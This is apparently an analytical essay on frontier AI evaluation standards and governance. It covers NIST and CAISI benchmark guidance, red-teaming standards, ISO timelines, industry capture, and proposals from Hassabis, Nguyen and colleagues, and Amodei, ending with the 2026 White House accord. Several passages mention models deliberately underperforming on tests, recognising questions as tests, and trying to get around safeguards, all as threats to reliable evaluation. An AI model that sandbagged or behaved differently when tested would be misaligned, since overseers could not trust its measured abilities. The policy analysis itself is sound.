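Much of the public work on better measurement comes from NIST. In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. It is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that such benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The guide could make scores easier to reproduce, but scores on a saturated benchmark would still reveal little.

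NIST also notes that some benchmark reports omit error bars and that many evaluations lack a relevant human baseline. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, uses results from 22 frontier models to demonstrate statistical methods that often quantify the uncertainty in scores more precisely. The three benchmarks it uses cover general knowledge and reasoning, so the methods would still need to be validated on tests of dangerous abilities. They also cannot correct for a model that underperforms on purpose.

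Work on a formal testing standard is less advanced. NIST circulated an *Outline* for one in 2025, which put specific test methods in an appendix because they were so diverse and, in some cases, immature. NIST intended the text as an overarching framework to accompany ISO/IEC's own testing standards. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes a later draft, which sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. That suits a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but two frontier developers could follow the same stages and produce results that could not be compared.

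Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is closer to what frontier standards need. ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on AI testing, covers benchmarking and red teaming. A common method would be valuable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they complete and what tools the model has. A standard can specify most of these conditions, but it cannot ensure that testers think of attacks nobody has yet discovered.

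Governments that test models have agreed on less about how to measure frontier risks. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, leaves out three things a frontier standard would need: red teaming of safeguards, the interpretation of results, and tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. It does say that many of its practices apply to agent testing.

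NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on secret data so that they cannot learn the answers in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This addresses one way of gaming an outcome standard. However, the programme starts with models that interpret images and text, not with frontier risks, and a model might still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the test itself. The White House has been even more secretive. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, so standards committees could not build on it.

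OpenAI favours disclosure, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what frontier assessments increasingly need to report: which system the evaluators tested, what tools and testing software they used, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. Reporting these details would have exposed the mix-up between the two versions of Mythos Preview. It would also show readers that one laboratory allowed a single attempt and another allowed sixteen. Readers would then know that the scores were not comparable, but not which was closer to the real danger.

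Uplift studies come closer to measuring that danger. Researchers typically give some participants access to a model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do. This shows how much the model helps people, which a benchmark score does not. However, the studies are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot safely let participants build a real weapon, so they use substitute tasks. On 24 November 2026 CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published draft guidance on evaluating uplift. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

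## Who should write frontier standards, and how quickly

Someone has to turn testing methods like these into agreed rules before new models make them obsolete. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about whether the established standards bodies can do this for advanced AI. Some of the experts write standards, some work at rival organisations such as business consortia, and others use standards in government or industry. The researchers needed interviews because standards bodies publish little about who proposes or drafts a standard.

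Their test case was unfair bias in language models, and they warn that it doesn't represent every issue in advanced AI. Some of the findings are specific to fairness. One interviewee pointed out, for example, that a system following an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal in Britain. Countries probably disagree less about whether AI should help people make biological weapons, though they may disagree about how much risk to accept. The findings about procedure are easier to apply elsewhere, because the same committees would use the same procedures to write a standard on catastrophic risk.

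### How long a standard takes

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If a committee had begun an 18-month project in April 2025, based on the expert hacking challenges that no model could then complete, it would have published the standard in October 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was already succeeding at those challenges most of the time six months earlier.

The EU produced a code of practice for AI much faster than it produced harmonised standards. The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first to be completed, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, 38 months after the request. The EU has postponed the duties these standards support, partly because the standards were not ready. For general-purpose models, the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice instead. They started in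 September 2024 and published the final text a little over nine months later, in July 2025.

Writing the code was a different job from writing the harmonised standards. The experts consulted companies, academics and civil society but did not need a consensus among them. Their code also addresses a small group of developers, while the harmonised standards have to suit the makers of everything from hiring software to medical devices.

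Some of the delay is useful because it gives a charity or a small country's delegation time to find a loophole in a draft and object to it while the draft is in committee. ISO and IEC have shortcuts, including one that lets an outside organisation write its own specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts bring less rigorous scrutiny, which makes capture by companies more likely, and are still slow compared with AI development.

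### Who has time to take part

Companies can capture a standards process without bribery or bad faith, because the work takes a great deal of time and they can pay people to do it. One interviewee said that big technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process, by which time the quickest standards are finished.

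Multinational companies can influence several countries' votes at ISO and IEC by placing experts on their national committees. Delegates from the Global South often abstain because they take less part in the discussions.

Interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent from standards work, since they had no tradition of it and little reason to learn it. OpenAI now says it participates in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Its staff could bring knowledge of frontier models that the committee would otherwise lack, but they would also join a process in which company representatives already outweigh academics and civil society.

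Inviting more people reduces the imbalance but slows the work. Interviewees said many new participants could not attend consistently, so newcomers kept reopening questions the others had nearly agreed on. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South, which might let the same people stay for a whole project.

### Dividing the work

One option is to bypass the established standards bodies. ISO tried to write standards for the internet but lost out to a newer group, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this would work for AI safety. Internet companies needed common standards for their networks to connect, while AI companies need outside pressure to adopt safety standards. The established bodies also already have ties to governments and certifiers.

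They would therefore have standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-understood procedures such as risk management. More agile partners, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, would write the "leading-edge" test specifications. The INCITS project on frontier risk management would fit the standards bodies' role. So far, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI have formal links to SC 42, but the safety institutes' links with standards bodies appear weak.

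This division speeds up standard-setting but shifts the problem of capture to whoever chooses the questions, the number of attempts and the pass mark, because those choices largely determine how demanding the standard is. A consortium can make them with fewer procedural protections than ISO.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the nonprofit Linux Foundation hosts, plans to supply some of this detail. It intends to publish open specifications that turn international standards and existing frameworks into criteria an assessor can apply. OpenAI expects this to make evidence easier to reuse, so a business that builds on someone else's model might not have to repeat every check. The criteria could fill a real gap, but they would cover OpenAI, which helped to create the organisation writing them. Outsiders could spot a weak criterion in the published specifications, but publication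 alone would not let them change it.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new US organisation that would write the tests and run them. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private organisation regulates American stockbrokers, who pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. His Frontier AI Standards Body would work as follows:

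1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer shares a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
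3. The body updates its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replaces saturated benchmarks. It begins by consulting the developers, then builds up the expertise to write secret tests that they cannot train for.
4. Participation starts as voluntary. Once the assessment has proved effective and robust, a frontier model has to pass it before anyone can deploy it in the US.

Industry would provide most of the standards body's money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

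With quarterly updates, the body could revise its tests six times in the 18 months that ISO needs for its quickest standards. Thirty days is long enough to run automated benchmarks, but probably too short for a new study of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A developer could also keep a model's benchmark scores below the threshold by testing it with few attempts or weak tools, so the body would need to run those tests itself.

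Hassabis gives no date for making the tests compulsory and does not say who would decide whether they had been shown to work. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, called for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

The plan won wide support in the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, dismissed it as a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of the harm.

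### Who pays the examiner

Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the bonds they were selling. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers to a more generous rival, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. With a single standards body, developers could not switch to a rival, but they could still resist an increase in its budget or press for easier tests.

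FINRA's record gives critics some support. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it too has an interest in the matter.

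FINRA tries to limit industry influence by requiring the public members of its board to outnumber the industry's. Nguyen and colleagues do not think this is enough, because the public members can have conflicts of interest of their own, which change over time. They would divide the new body's work into three functions with separate structures and finances:

- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for them.
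- **Infrastructure** consists of the shared tools that make results comparable. Companies could fund it through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluations** apply the specifications to particular models. Institutions with a record of public-interest work should carry them out. RAND, for example, could contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights.

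This design protects the specifications from conflicts of interest better than it protects the evaluations. The rating agencies' conflict of interest affected their ratings, which correspond to the evaluations here, and Nguyen and colleagues are less definite about who would pay for evaluations. They do propose that companies commit money and access together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They don't say who would provide the neutral funding for specifications.

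Their proposal also covers models that companies use internally but have not released. Under Hassabis's plan, models are reviewed only shortly before release, so a developer could run a dangerous model inside the company for months without a review. Evaluators currently get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time, and under a non-disclosure agreement.

Wider access would make the body a prime target for spies, because it could examine every leading company's unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body publish unclassified ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence and classify the most sensitive details. They would also reserve seats for allied governments, which might otherwise distrust an American body funded by American companies.

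### A federal agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would rely on government. A Japanese trade-press column, クラウド Watch's *AIを作った者が自らへの縛りを求める Anthropic CEOの異端の提言* (2026), describes his proposal as safety regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. A public agency with that power would not depend on developers for funding or cooperation.

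A government standards body might still depend on AI companies for expertise. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and two of those planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

Amodei (2026) bases his case for a new agency on the speed of AI progress. *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the coding at the major AI developers. Congress, by contrast, can take several years to act. Amodei says that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had therefore concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, which he now considers insufficient. His proposal could face the same delay, because Congress would normally have to pass a law to create the agency. Once the agency existed, though, it could update technical rules without waiting for another law.

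*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei set out five principles for AI legislation in an essay on 30 November and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may improve the chances of a law. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

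OpenAI wants to strengthen CAISI, an existing office, to develop technical expertise, evaluate frontier models and support independent assessors. Similar institutions in other countries would share its methods and accept each other's evidence. OpenAI says that testing by CAISI and its British counterpart has already led to concrete improvements in its systems. These tasks are technical and don't include a power like the FAA's to ground aircraft.

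CAISI has also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had worked for Anthropic. Kahn adds that CAISI was thought to have lost influence as federal departments fought over who should lead on AI. Public funding would keep such an office from depending on companies, but it would not prevent this kind of political interference.

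### From a draft order to a voluntary accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for advanced models. Companies would give the government access to the models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By early July officials were negotiating release standards with the companies, as Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

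The administration also considered a body like the one Hassabis proposed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for the SEC to supervise it, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn describes. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the developers of the most advanced models. The order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

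The testing framework from the June order was finished by then but remained secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen it, while open-source developers had largely been left out. Those companies could prepare for the tests and argue for changes, an advantage a consensus committee would not have given them so openly.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that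 oversees the rest. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord does not specify who qualifies as an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, a gap Avani Desai criticises in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Her firm sells AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it would probably benefit from the accreditation rules she favours. Her examples are still persuasive. A company could satisfy the accord with an assessment by the firm that designed its controls, or with one whose scope was so narrow that it left out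 the main risks.

A White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

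On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed the first deadlines. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

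The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls the auditors will examine. Those standards are also internal, so unless the companies agree on common ones at their regular meetings, each of the six companies' auditors could apply a different set of rules.
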